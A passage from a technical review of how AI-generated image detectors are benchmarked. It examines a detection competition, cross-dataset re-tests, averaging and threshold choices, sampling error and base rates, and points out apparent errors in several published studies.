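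The two final tests, one public and one private, each had 2,500 images. Half were real, and the rest came from ten generators, five of them closed services. The organisers altered half of the images in each class. The report's abstract describes a ROC-AUC over the full test set, but the ranking used only the altered images and averaged the results from the two tests. The public test's labels stayed secret until the competition ended, and the private test's labels are still unpublished. The table shows the top nine teams' ROC-AUC.

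| Team | Altered, public test | Altered, private test | Altered, average | Untouched, private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 0.9738 | 0.9707 | 0.9723 | 0.9969 |
| Ant International | 0.9731 | 0.9711 | 0.9721 | 0.9971 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.9215 | 0.9286 | 0.9251 | 0.9809 |
| INTSIG | 0.9090 | 0.9171 | 0.9130 | 0.9895 |
| vincentlc | 0.8633 | 0.8828 | 0.8730 | 0.9557 |
| UESTC | 0.8558 | 0.8800 | 0.8679 | 0.9764 |
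| Reagvis Labs | 0.8474 | 0.8733 | 0.8603 | 0.9481 |
| PSU | 0.8334 | 0.8483 | 0.8408 | 0.9322 |
| Shallow Real | 0.8302 | 0.8370 | 0.8336 | 0.9951 |

The first two teams are effectively tied. Each altered test has about 625 photographs and 625 fakes. With n images in each class, a standard approximation for the uncertainty of a ROC-AUC of A is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / n²

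where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.97 and n = 625, the standard error is about 0.005. MICV won by 0.0002, and Ant International was ahead on the private test. The gap of 0.047 to third place is too large for chance to explain.

The alterations separated Shallow Real from the winners. It nearly matched them on untouched images but came ninth on altered ones. Its detector used one DINOv3 network of moderate size, trained on the official images and Community Forensics. The winners' detectors were much larger. MICV combined six DINOv3 networks, trained on millions of images and on increasingly severe chains of alterations. Ant International combined two networks totalling 14 billion parameters and trained on about a million images with up to six alterations each. Its detector processes 2.21 images a second on a high-end graphics card, or about 190,000 a day, which is slow for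 a large platform. The ranking does not include running costs.

### What a hidden test prevents

Hidden labels stop teams from training on the test labels or choosing a threshold, checkpoint or design that happens to suit the test images, which are leaks that affect public collections such as GenImage. The organisers also reran each team's model, so a team could not submit labels assigned by hand. Seven of the nine teams did better on the private test than on the public one, so the results give little sign of overfitting to the public test. That check is weaker than it looks, because the two tests share five generators and most of their alterations.

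The organisers reserved the newest models for the test, but the rules let teams add their own data, so secrecy did not keep the test generators out of training. MICV bought images from Seedream, GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro and generated others with Qwen-Image and Z-Image. The private test included images from Seedream 5 Lite, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Z-Image Turbo. The high scores show what a well-funded team can achieve by collecting images from every generator it can reach. The result is useful because a detector's operator would do the same, but it is weak evidence about performance on generators that nobody has sampled.

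Competitors can also learn from the images when the labels are secret. TeleAI-TeleGuard looked through the validation set and added speckle noise, a colour cast and a moiré pattern to its training because they matched what it saw there. INTSIG trained two of its five models on Chameleon, RRDataset and the test part of AIGIBench. TeleAI-TeleGuard also used Chameleon, so neither team's detector can be fairly tested on the collections it used.

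A hidden test set also overstates detectors' performance if it comes from the same pipeline as the training data. The competition's training and test photographs came from the same web collections and passed through the same filters. The effect can be large. A retrained version of the detector DIRE had a ROC-AUC of 0.973 on the ordinary test of REALIS, which shares its photograph sources and some of its organisers with the competition, but 0.686 on Chameleon. Outsiders also cannot inspect a private test for wrong labels, duplicates or shortcuts, so they have to trust the organisers' checks.

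The gap between the competition's winning score of 0.972 and the best REALIS score of 0.752 has at least three causes. The competition teams used far larger models and added data from the test's generators. They could train on any alteration, while the REALIS rules excluded several groups of alterations from training. REALIS-Expert also contains images that the researchers chose for their difficulty. On the ordinary altered test set, the retrained UFD reached 0.863, close to the scores in the middle of the competition's ranking.

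### How web results compare with controlled ones

Both kinds of test show that a high score on the older suites is a poor predictor of performance elsewhere. The published detector RINE did well on GenImage but poorly on REALIS-Expert, and its ROC-AUC on Chameleon was 0.514. Training on better-matched data helped in both kinds of test. It improved Chen and colleagues' results on recompressed GenImage and Chameleon, and retraining on REALIS raised UFD's ROC-AUC on Chameleon from 0.433 to 0.742 and SAFE's from 0.546 to 0.722.

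Results differ on which images are hard to detect. In the DailyBench study, the off-the-shelf detector FPD did much better on web images than on images from the seven recent generators, despite the reputation of web collections for difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained a detector only on COCO photographs and autoencoder copies of them, and it did well on three web collections. WildRF and Chameleon stop in 2024, so they contain no images from GPT-Image 2 or Nano Banana 2. Web collections go out of date like any others, and this is harder to notice when the images have no generator labels.

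Retraining can also raise a detector's scores on one kind of test and lower them on the other. When Jiang and colleagues retrained detectors on Qwen-Image, scores rose on recent generators and fell on web images. A team that used only the controlled test would have counted the change as an improvement. Without generator labels or the images' processing history, the researchers could not trace the cause of the drop on web images.

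## Re-tests of published detectors across many datasets

A detector's developers usually choose the datasets on which they report its results. In a re-test, other researchers run the detector and competing detectors on datasets they choose themselves. This shows whether a detector that leads on one benchmark also leads on others.

### Twenty-three released detectors on twelve datasets

In one of the largest re-tests, Ren and colleagues ran 23 released versions of 16 detectors, without retraining, on 12 datasets covering 291 generators. They resized every image to fit each network and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

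The ranking of the detectors varied widely between datasets. Ren and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two datasets rank the detectors identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Between pairs of datasets it ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. SAFE scored 99.8% on GenImage and 3.2% on the Community Forensics test set. The newest detector from Community Forensics was the most stable and never ranked below fourth.

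These figures should be read with caution. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Scam.ai, a detection company, and the study covers no commercial detectors. More importantly, some of the "accuracy" figures appear to be fake recall, the share of fakes correctly identified. Ren and colleagues write that they balanced their test samples, but one dataset is named "MNW_fake", and several scores are close to zero. A program that always answers "real" would score 50% on a balanced sample. Ojha and colleagues' detector scored 0.2% on the Community Forensics test, so if that sample was balanced, the detector misjudged almost every photograph as well as almost every fake. A test that contains only fakes would explain the score much better.

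The study's claim that detectors reach only 18–30% accuracy on recent commercial generators rests on MNW_fake. Average accuracy was 18% for Adobe's Firefly v4, 21% for FLUX Dev and 24% for Midjourney v7. If these figures are recall, the average detector missed about four in five of the images. Recall does not measure false alarms, so the figures do not show that detectors did worse than guessing. The same doubt applies to the reported fall in average accuracy from about 79% on generators from 2020–2021 to 38% on those from 2024.

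Mixing fakes-only and balanced datasets also weakens the rank correlations. A detector that calls nearly everything fake does well on a fakes-only dataset and badly on a balanced one, so its rank can change even if it behaves the same way on both.

Ren and colleagues also misdescribe several of the detectors and one of the datasets they tested. They list SAFE as "SAFE (FatFormer)" and call it an ensemble, although SAFE and FatFormer are separate detectors and SAFE is a single small network. They classify Ojha and colleagues' detector as a frequency method, although it uses features from a general vision-language model, and they describe AIDE as a plain ResNet-50. They say the Chameleon dataset contains images from a single generator of that name, but its images were collected from AI-art sites. These errors make it hard to know which weights the team ran.

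The printed results contain inconsistencies too. Of the 19 detector versions with scores on all 12 datasets, 14 have an accuracy on AI-GenBench within 0.1 percentage points of their accuracy on a set of Nano Banana images. AI-GenBench spans dozens of generators, so such close agreement is unlikely to be chance, and one column probably contains copied values. The text names PatchCraft as the leader on GenImage, but ten detectors score higher in the full table. The paper gives a rank correlation of about 0.23 between GenImage and MNW_fake, but the scores of those 19 versions give about 0.46.

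The broad finding, that rankings change between datasets, does not depend on this study alone. Its exact percentages and correlations are less trustworthy.

### Other re-tests

Gushchin and colleagues published ROC-AUC scores for 11 off-the-shelf detectors on both GenImage and the open-weight part of REALIS-Expert. RINE, the best on GenImage at 0.973, ranked tenth on the altered REALIS-Expert images at 0.443. The rank correlation between the detectors' scores on GenImage and on the untouched REALIS-Expert images was 0.10. On the altered images, all 11 detectors scored between 0.42 and 0.54, so their order there means little.

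One result in the REALIS team's study looks like an error. AIDE had a ROC-AUC of 0.081 on GenImage, so it separated the classes well but in the wrong direction. Reversing its scores would give 0.919. In *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025) measured an average precision of 98.1% for AIDE's official weights on a sample of GenImage, so the REALIS test code probably swapped the labels.

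Tasnim and colleagues set up 14 detectors but left out four, partly because these generalized poorly, so the published average overstates the field's performance. They ran the other ten on seven datasets, keeping each detector's own preprocessing. On ForenSynths, FatFormer was best at 98.4% and NPR was last at 60.5%. On MNW, a collection of images from recent generators and the likely source of MNW_fake, NPR was first at 91.1%, while FreqNet, fourth on ForenSynths, was last at 1.6%. The MNW figures are also recall, because average precision requires photographs.

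Tasnim and colleagues attribute NPR's success on MNW to a bias towards answering "fake", which a faulty setup may have caused. NPR's developers trained it on ProGAN images, yet it scored only 58.1% on ProGAN in this study. When Li and colleagues retrained NPR, it correctly classified 100% of the photographs and 98.9% of the fakes in the ProGAN test set.

For their own study, AIGIBench, Li and colleagues retrained all 11 detectors with each method's original settings instead of testing released weights. The table shows results for the versions trained on both ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over 25 test sets, five of which contain face swaps. The last column shows recall after JPEG compression at quality 50.

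| Detector | Photographs recognised | Fakes caught | Accuracy | Fakes caught after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.8% | 63.0% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| AIDE | 88.1% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 1.5% |
| LaDeDa | 91.7% | 54.9% | 73.4% | 0.0% |
| CLIPDetection (Ojha and colleagues) | 73.3% | 71.5% | 72.5% | 33.0% |
| DFFreq | 89.6% | 51.9% | 71.1% | 0.1% |
| NPR | 93.8% | 41.9% | 67.9% | 0.2% |
| FreqNet | 65.9% | 66.4% | 66.2% | 1.4% |
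| LGrad | 85.8% | 39.6% | 62.9% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.7% | 27.9% | 61.9% | 0.1% |
| Gram-Net | 90.5% | 26.6% | 58.6% | 1.2% |
| CNNDetection | 98.2% | 11.6% | 54.9% | 17.2% |

SAFE had the highest accuracy. It caught 99.8% of the FLUX.1-dev images but only 1.8% of those from DALL-E 3, while CLIPDetection caught 86.6% and 75.2%, respectively. After JPEG compression, SAFE missed every fake and CLIPDetection caught the most. An operator who expects recompressed images would therefore choose a different detector from one who looks only at accuracy.

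### Why a re-test does not explain a failure

Published detectors usually differ in their networks, training images and preprocessing, so a low score on a new dataset is not enough to identify the cause of the failure. Experiments that change one of these factors at a time show that each can have a large effect.

#### Preprocessing

Li and colleagues tested six of their retrained detectors on both resized and cropped images.

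| Detector | Accuracy, resized | Rank | Accuracy, cropped | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaDeDa | 73.4% | 1 | 77.5% | 2 |
| CLIPDetection | 72.5% | 2 | 66.5% | 6 |
| DFFreq | 71.1% | 3 | 74.4% | 3 |
| NPR | 67.9% | 4 | 68.2% | 5 |
| FreqNet | 66.2% | 5 | 74.2% | 4 |
| SAFE | 64.9% | 6 | 79.9% | 1 |

The rank correlation between the two columns follows from the formula

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

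where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks and n is the number of detectors. The squared differences add up to 44, so ρ = 1 − 264/210, or −0.26. Cropping moved SAFE from last place to first, mainly because it recognised 96.8% of photographs instead of 63.3%.

The main AIGIBench results use cropped images for SAFE and resized images for the other five detectors. This follows the original settings but exaggerates SAFE's lead over LaDeDa, which is 6.5 points in the main results and 2.4 points when both use crops.

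Ren and colleagues resized every image, which may have hurt any detector that relies on fine pixel detail. In *GlobalForge* (2026), a version of Ojha and colleagues' detector trained on crops lost about 8.8 points of balanced accuracy on GenImage when the test images were resized, while a version trained on resized images lost almost nothing.

#### Training data

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, compared released and retrained detectors on images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. The released versions of 15 detectors scored between 38.8% and 55.4%. The team then retrained the same designs on 12,660 images, 5% of the dataset. AIDE rose from 49.7% to 87.1% and LTD from 50.0% to 87.1%, but SAFE rose only from 50.0% to 57.9%. The rankings before and after retraining had a correlation of 0.00, although the released scores were so close together that their order was partly noise.

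AIDE's low score with its released weights was therefore not due to a limit of its design. But the retrained version had been trained on images from every generator in the test, and it lost its advantage on other data. On DailyBench, it scored 52.3% and identified only 20.7% of the photographs as real, while LTD scored 51.9%. The simpler CNNDetection came third among the retrained designs on AIGI-26, at 84.8%, but beat both on DailyBench, at 66.1%.

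When the new training images come from older generators, retraining can change much less. Amanzadi and colleagues retrained detectors on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 and averaged accuracy over samples of GenImage, Chameleon and ImagiNet. AIDE's average fell from 73.9% to 72.5%, and NPR's rose from 68.2% to 72.8%. Retraining can also help on some generators and hurt on others. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' tests, it raised RINE's accuracy on GPT-Image-2 from 50.4% to 68.3% but lowered it on Stable Diffusion 1.3 from 81.6% to 70.7%.

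#### Architecture

Ren and colleagues conclude that training data matters more than architecture, but some of their results suggest the opposite. They tested DRCT with two networks, each trained on two sets of Stable Diffusion images. On the Diffusion1kStep and WildFake datasets, changing the training set moved accuracy by at most 3.4 points, while changing the network moved it by 24 to 29 points. This was a weak test of training data, because the two training sets came from versions 1.4 and 2 of the same model. AIDE's training sets differed more, and it scored 53.5% on MNW_fake when trained on GenImage but 4.7% when trained on ProGAN.

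*Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors* (2024) uses a cleaner design, training a single ResNet architecture on six datasets in turn and testing each version on 15 others. Differences between the versions therefore reflect their training images, but the results may not apply to other networks.

#### How much each change reorders the detectors

The table collects rank correlations calculated from the published scores.

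| Study | What changed | Detectors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gushchin and colleagues | GenImage to REALIS-Expert | 11 | 0.10 |
| Tasnim and colleagues | ForenSynths to MNW (recall only) | 10 | −0.27 |
| Ding and colleagues | AIGI-26 to DailyBench, same retrained weights | 17 | 0.28 |
| Ding and colleagues | Released weights to retrained weights | 15 | 0.00 |
| Li and colleagues | Resized to cropped images | 6 | −0.26 |

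The correlations are imprecise because there are so few detectors. The correlation between two unrelated rankings would typically differ from zero by about 0.25 for 17 detectors and 0.45 for six. Still, changing the weights or the preprocessing reordered detectors about as much as changing the dataset did. The results of a re-test that does not fix these choices may therefore depend as much on its setup as on the detectors.

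### Rules for a fair comparison

As a first safeguard, a benchmark can require every detector to reproduce a known result before it is tested on new images. *DetectZoo* (2026) describes a toolkit that runs published detectors with their official preprocessing and test protocols, and it reproduced most published scores across five image datasets. A reproduction check would have caught NPR's 58.1% on ProGAN and AIDE's reversed scores on GenImage.

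All detectors should then receive identical files, as in the tests by Ding and colleagues, who re-encoded every image as a JPEG and removed its metadata. In the main results, each detector should use its official crop or resize, because an operator would run it that way. A second run with the other method would show how much the score depends on this choice. Pellegrini and colleagues made this comparison on AI-GenBench, testing crop-trained and resize-trained detectors with both methods.

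Versions of a detector with different weights can share the same name. Two released versions of the Community Forensics detector scored 78.7% and 71.2% on MNW_fake in Ren and colleagues' tests. The benchmark should record each detector's exact weight file, its release date, the generators used in training and the source of the training photographs.

Released and retrained detectors belong in separate rankings. The released ranking shows what an operator gets by downloading a detector, and the retrained ranking shows which design learns best from the same images. *GlobalForge* mixes the two in its main comparison, which uses retrained versions of six rival detectors and the official weights of six others that are hard to retrain because their training is closely tied to their own datasets. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a gap between the groups comes from the designs or the training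 images. A benchmark could instead rank all 12 with released weights, then separately rank retrained versions of those that allow it.

For the retrained ranking, every detector should have the same training images, the same limit on extra data and a similar tuning budget. The builders should also set aside validation images. Ding and colleagues' dataset has only training and test sets, and they chose the best-scoring of six widths for their own detector, MAFDNet, apparently using the test images. MAFDNet scored 88.5% at that width and 87.7% at the next larger one, against 87.1% for AIDE and LTD, so the choice of width could account for much of its lead.

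Datasets that share images should not count as independent evidence. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026), an evaluation of one company's detector, found 88,000 images with matching filenames and labels in AIGCDetectBenchmark and GenImage. Ren and colleagues treat these as two datasets, and both were among the easiest in their study. Agreement between detector rankings on the two datasets partly reflects the shared images. A benchmark should remove duplicates between its test sets and any images that appear in detectors' public training data.

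Datasets that contain only fakes need their own reporting rule. *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors* reports recall for single-class datasets and balanced accuracy for combined datasets. Under this rule, NPR's 91.1% on MNW would appear as recall on fakes, next to its false positive rate on a fixed set of photographs, so readers would not mistake a bias towards "fake" for skill at detection.

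## What a single average accuracy hides

Even when a re-test holds the weights, preprocessing and images constant, researchers have to combine each detector's scores on many generators, usually by averaging, to produce one ranking. The choice of average can change which detector ranks first, and detectors with the same average can make opposite mistakes.

### Four ways to combine generators

Let n_g be the number of fakes from generator g in the test, and r_g the share of them that a detector catches. The test has G generators in F families, with G_f generators in family f.

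Pooled score = Σ n_g r_g / Σ n_g

Generator-macro average = (1/G) × Σ r_g

Family-macro average = (1/F) × Σ_f [(1/G_f) × Σ r_g over the generators in f]

Worst-generator score = the smallest r_g

The same formulas work for accuracy or ROC-AUC. Each average is a weighted sum of the r_g, and the weights reflect a guess about which fakes the detector will encounter. Pooling makes sense if the test set has the same mix of generators as a real platform. But in most benchmarks, n_g depends on how cheaply the researchers could produce images. The generator-macro average treats all generators as equally likely, so three versions of one model count three times. The family-macro average removes that repetition, but gives a family with one generator as much weight as a family with twenty. The worst-generator score suits a setting where a forger knows the detector and can choose the generator.

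### Three rows of DailyBench

The DailyBench tests of Jiang and colleagues use equal numbers of photographs and fakes for each of seven recent generators, so the average they report is a generator-macro average of balanced accuracy. The table breaks this average down for three detectors, including UniFD, the detector of Ojha and colleagues. The family column counts the five open models, which all work in a latent space, as one family and each closed service as a separate family.

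| Detector | Published average | Photographs recognised | Fakes caught, macro | Pooled | Family-macro | Worst generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 49.78% | 98.9% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LOTA | 49.77% | 8.5% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| ForgeLens | 59.37% | 99.8% | 18.9% | 5.5% | 35.2% | 0.0% |

UniFD and LOTA differ by 0.01 points on average, yet UniFD calls almost everything real and LOTA calls almost everything fake. Balanced accuracy cannot separate them because it depends only on the gap between two rates:

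balanced accuracy = 50% + ½ × (fake recall − false positive rate)

UniFD flags 0.7% of fakes and 1.1% of photographs, while LOTA flags 91.1% and 91.5%. Both flag fakes about 0.4 points less often than photographs, so neither is useful for telling these images apart. Their errors are very different, though. Out of 1,000 photographs, UniFD would wrongly flag about 11 and LOTA about 915.

Detectors that work to some extent can also have similar average accuracies but make different errors. NPR averages 67.5% and DDA, the detector of Chen and colleagues, 67.7%. NPR catches 73% of the fakes and wrongly flags 38% of the photographs, while DDA catches 49% and wrongly flags 14%.

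The formula also explains scores far below 50%. Wang and colleagues tested published detectors alongside their own, PRL, and report a balanced accuracy of 0.00% for NPR on images from CRN, one of the older generators in UniversalFakeDetect. To score zero, NPR must have called every photograph fake and every fake real. It separated the two classes perfectly, but with the labels reversed, so its average is worse than guessing would give.

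ForgeLens averages 59.37% balanced accuracy over the seven generators, but that figure doesn't describe its performance on any of them well. It scores 99.5% on GPT-Image 2, 62.1% on FLUX.2, 50.0% on Nano Banana 2 and between 50% and 54% on the other four. GPT-Image 2 accounts for 0.3% of the fakes in the test but three quarters of ForgeLens's macro recall. Without it, ForgeLens's average falls to 52.7%, below the 56.8% of another detector, DRCT. With all seven generators included, DRCT averages 56.4% and trails ForgeLens.

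### How the list of generators picks the winner

Suppose a benchmark has eight GANs and four commercial services. Detector A scores 99% on every GAN and 55% on every service, while detector B scores 85% on every GAN and 80% on every service. Averaged over the twelve generators, A scores 84.3% and B scores 83.3%, so A ranks higher even though it is 25 points worse on the commercial services.

| Detector | GANs (8) | Services (4) | Generator-macro | Family-macro | Worst generator |
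|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 55% | 84.3% | 77.0% | 55% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 80% |

A has the higher generator-macro average, but B has the higher family average, by a larger margin. A scores 14 points higher than B on each GAN and 25 points lower on each service, so A leads on the first average whenever GANs make up more than 25 / (25 + 14), or 64%, of the list. Here they make up 67%. Leaving out one GAN would put B ahead, 83.2% to 83.0%. Pooling the images can give GANs even more weight. With 5,000 images from each GAN and 500 from each service, A would score 96.9% and B 84.8%.

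Published results show the same pattern. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the detector C2P-CLIP scores 84.9% on UniversalFakeDetect, where GANs and other older networks supply more than half of the 19 subsets. The detector from *Aligned Datasets*, trained on autoencoder copies, scores 60.5%. On DRCT-2M, whose 16 subsets all come from Stable Diffusion models and their predecessor, C2P-CLIP scores 54.3% and the *Aligned Datasets* detector 95.1%. In a benchmark that mixed the two collections, C2P-CLIP would have the higher average if UniversalFakeDetect had more than 63% of the weight.

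Near-duplicate subsets can unintentionally change how a benchmark ranks detectors. UniversalFakeDetect includes three subsets from one latent diffusion model, run with different sampling settings. The *Aligned Datasets* detector scores 99.7% on each of them and averages 53.1% on the other 16. Its overall average would fall from 60.5% to 56.3% if the latent diffusion model were counted once and GLIDE, another model included at three settings, were also counted once.

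*GenShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrained eleven detectors on one dataset and averaged their accuracy over ten generators, three of which are versions of Janus. NPR averages 84.0%, behind LaRE at 85.0% and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 87.8%. If the three Janus versions counted as one generator, NPR would average 88.8%, ahead of LaRE at 86.2% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 87.9%.

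Averaging a detector's accuracy across versions of the same generator can hide large differences. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 99.6% and 99.8% on two versions of Janus but 63.0% on the third. On FLUX it scores 54.2%, close to guessing, although its overall average looks respectable.

Two detectors can also have nearly the same average but different worst cases. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors on 30 test sets. The paper's own method learns only from photographs and measures how much an image departs from what a compression model predicts. Its best version had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.894 for DMID (listed in the paper as Corvi2023). DMID scored a perfect 1.000 on ten test sets but only 0.505 to 0.608 on three others. The photograph-based method was rarely perfect but never fell below 0.651, so an operator who does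 not know which generator will come next might reasonably prefer it.

Uneven weights can distort the ranking, and they can also make an image property seem to affect detection more than it does. Gushchin and colleagues looked in REALIS for properties that make detection harder, such as estimated noise, fine detail and visual appeal. Several seemed to matter in the pooled data, but most of the association disappeared when each generator had equal weight, because the hard generators had produced more of the images with those properties. Pooled scores may therefore suggest that detectors fail on noisy images when the detectors actually fail on images from one generator.

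### Fakes without photographs, and unequal classes

Some test sets contain only fakes, and averaging them with balanced sets favors detectors that tend to label images fake. Wang and colleagues average over eleven benchmarks. Ten include real photographs, but EvalGEN has none, so its column shows only the share of fakes detected. With ten balanced sets and one fake-only set, labeling every image real would average 45.5%, and labeling every image fake would average 54.5%. The detector SAFE scores 1.1% on EvalGEN and 45.6% overall, almost exactly what labeling every image real would score.

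Including EvalGEN also changes the ranking of working detectors. Effort catches 94.4% of EvalGEN's images and averages 70.1% over all eleven benchmarks, just ahead of DRCT at 69.7%. Without EvalGEN, the only one of the eleven that has no photographs, DRCT leads by 71.5% to 67.6%.

Plain accuracy causes a milder version of this problem when one class is larger. The part of DailyBench with locally edited photographs has more fakes than real images. On it, UniFD has a plain accuracy of 40.2% and LOTA 58.8%, but their balanced accuracies are 50.5% and 49.9%. Nearly all of the almost 19-point gap in plain accuracy comes from the ratio of fakes to real images.

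Average precision also shifts with that ratio. A detector that guesses has an average precision equal to the share of fakes in the test, which is 0.50 on a balanced set, 0.43 on Chameleon and 0.75 on SynthWildX, which has three fakes for every photograph. An average precision of 0.80 would be well above guessing on Chameleon but only slightly above it on SynthWildX. Macro averages of average precision are comparable between studies only if each generator's ratio of fakes to photographs is the same in both.

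### The threshold problem

A simple model shows how DMID could have a ROC-AUC of about 0.92 on a FLUX.1-dev variant in REALIS and still catch only 35% of the fakes at the default threshold. Suppose the scores of photographs and fakes follow two bell curves of equal width. A ROC-AUC of 0.92 then puts the centres of the curves about 2 standard deviations apart. If only 35% of the fakes score above the threshold, it lies above the centre of the fakes' curve, and only about 0.9% of photographs exceed it. Lowering the threshold would catch more fakes but also flag more photographs.

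| Photographs wrongly flagged | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| 16% | 84% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 28% |

DMID's actual scores may not follow bell curves, but under the model the 35% can be read in two ways. The threshold may be far too strict for a user who wants to catch most fakes and can accept false alarms. It may be about right for a user who can accept almost none, in which case the detector is weaker than its ROC-AUC suggests. Gushchin and colleagues therefore advise reading recall together with the false positive rate.

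Xu and colleagues' results show why ranking and threshold need separate scores. On images from the original Janus model, LaRE and the older detector CNNSpot have similar accuracy (70.8% and 70.0%), but LaRE's average precision is 99.3% and CNNSpot's is 86.0%. A better threshold would fix most of LaRE's errors, but CNNSpot ranks many fakes below photographs, which no threshold can correct.

#### The case for ROC-AUC, and the objection

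Detectors produce scores on different scales, and their developers often set the threshold at 0.5 out of habit. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a poor default that an operator could easily change doesn't lower a good detector's result. Researchers can also compare generators without choosing a threshold for each one. When all generators share one set of photographs, as in REALIS, the pooled ROC-AUC is exactly the average of the per-generator values, weighted by each generator's number of fakes, so the effect of the weights is easy to trace.

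The objection is that a moderator needs a verdict, and usually a verdict at a low false positive rate. ROC-AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, including rates of 50% that no platform would tolerate. Two invented detectors make the point:

- Detector X gives 84% of the fakes a higher score than any photograph, and scatters the remaining fakes among the photographs at random.
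- Detector Y gives 84% of the photographs a lower score than any fake, and scatters the remaining photographs among the fakes at random.

Detectors X and Y both have a ROC-AUC of 0.92, but if the operator allows one false alarm in 200 photographs, X catches 84% of the fakes and Y catches 3%.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares detectors of AI-written text under a policy cap, the highest error rate the policymaker will tolerate. The method works equally well for images. Of the four text detectors in the study, only Pangram kept false positives at or below 0.5% without losing its ability to catch AI text. A cap ties the comparison to a practical decision, but different users need different caps, so a benchmark should report recall at several, such as 5%, 1% and 0.5%.

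#### Where the threshold comes from

Jiang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 for every detector and do not calibrate it for particular datasets. This is fair in that no detector benefits from the test labels, and it shows the performance a user of the released program would see. In the bell-curve model of DMID, choosing the best threshold on the test images instead would raise balanced accuracy from 67% to 84% without changing the detector.

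Setting the threshold from a separate set of photographs avoids both problems, but those photographs have to resemble the ones the detector will be used on. Cozzolino and colleagues plotted balanced accuracy against the threshold for each source of photographs. The best threshold varied by source for most detectors, and only their own method had nearly the same best threshold for every source. They conclude that accuracy depends critically on the threshold and that detectors may need calibration data. Heavy compression or resizing, both common on the web, can make their method's statistics unreliable.

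Calibrating a detector to a strict cap on false positives takes many real photographs. If an operator has 1,000 and sets the threshold so that five score above it, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.2%. With 10,000 photographs and 50 above the threshold, the range narrows to about 0.4–0.7%.

### Photographs that appear many times

Benchmarks often pair the same photographs with fakes from many generators. Cozzolino and colleagues used about 29,000 fakes and 6,000 photographs, so the same photographs appeared in several of their 30 test sets. Keeping the photographs the same has the advantage that any difference between a detector's scores on two generators can come only from the fakes.

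A test that reuses photographs has fewer independent images than it appears to. Suppose eight generators each supply 1,000 fakes, all compared with the same 1,000 photographs, and the detector is 90% accurate on both classes. Treating the photographs as 8,000 separate images gives a standard error of 0.24 percentage points for average balanced accuracy. The correct figure is 0.50 points, because every mistake on a photograph counts eight times.

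The choice of photographs can also determine the average. The detector DIRE averages a ROC-AUC of 0.746 over the 30 test sets. It averages 0.997 on the ten sets with COCO photographs and 0.455, slightly worse than guessing, on the eight with RAISE photographs. For DALL-E 2 alone, it scores 0.999 with COCO and 0.447 with RAISE. Cozzolino and colleagues suspect a JPEG shortcut, like the one in GenImage. Whatever the cause, DIRE's 0.746 mostly reflects how many sets used each source of photographs. A benchmark with several sources should show results for each one before averaging them.

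### Sampling error

A detector that makes no mistakes on 100 photographs may still have a false positive rate of about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.97^100, or 4.8%, so the test cannot confidently rule that rate out. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no errors on n images, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the false positive rate is at most 0.5% therefore takes about 600 photographs with no errors, or about 950 with one.

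The ordinary margin-of-error formula fails in exactly these cases, since it gives ±0 when a detector makes no mistakes. The Wilson interval behaves better:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of images and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a detector classifies all 100 photographs correctly, the interval runs from 96.3% to 100%, so the false positive rate could be as high as 3.7%. This is a little higher than the 3% above because this interval allows for error in both directions.

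*Introducing Pangram Image 1.0* (Kasahara, 2026) reports that the detection company Pangram's own detector reached 99.96% accuracy on 100 photographs and 1,200 fakes, made by having 12 current generators imitate each photograph. That figure is consistent with a balanced accuracy with one missed fake and no false alarms, (100% + 99.92%) / 2. With one mistake, plain accuracy over all 1,300 images would be 99.92%.

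The result is strong evidence that the detector recognises images from these generators. If it missed only one of the 1,200 fakes, its recall on every generator in the test was at least 99 out of 100. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker because it comes from only 100 photographs. The 1,200 fakes also show only 100 scenes, so they are less informative than 1,200 unrelated pictures would be.

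#### Error from the choice of generators

An interval based on the number of images shows only how much the score would change with new images from the same generators. Measured this way, ForgeLens's macro recall of 18.9% on DailyBench has a standard error of only 0.1 points. How ForgeLens will do on other recent generators is much more uncertain. Its recall on the benchmark's seven generators ranges from 0% to 98.9%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. If the seven were a random sample of recent generators, the standard error of the average would be 36 / √7, or about 14 points.

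The 14 points are a rough indication at best, because nobody samples generators at random. They are still enough to show that more images from the same seven models would barely reduce the uncertainty about how ForgeLens performs on an eighth, so money for new images is usually better spent on a new generator.

### Base rates

Most benchmarks contain about as many fakes as photographs, while a platform or newsroom may see far fewer fakes. This changes the meaning of a flag. If a share π of all images is fake, the detector catches a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of photographs, the share of flagged images that are really fake is

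πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

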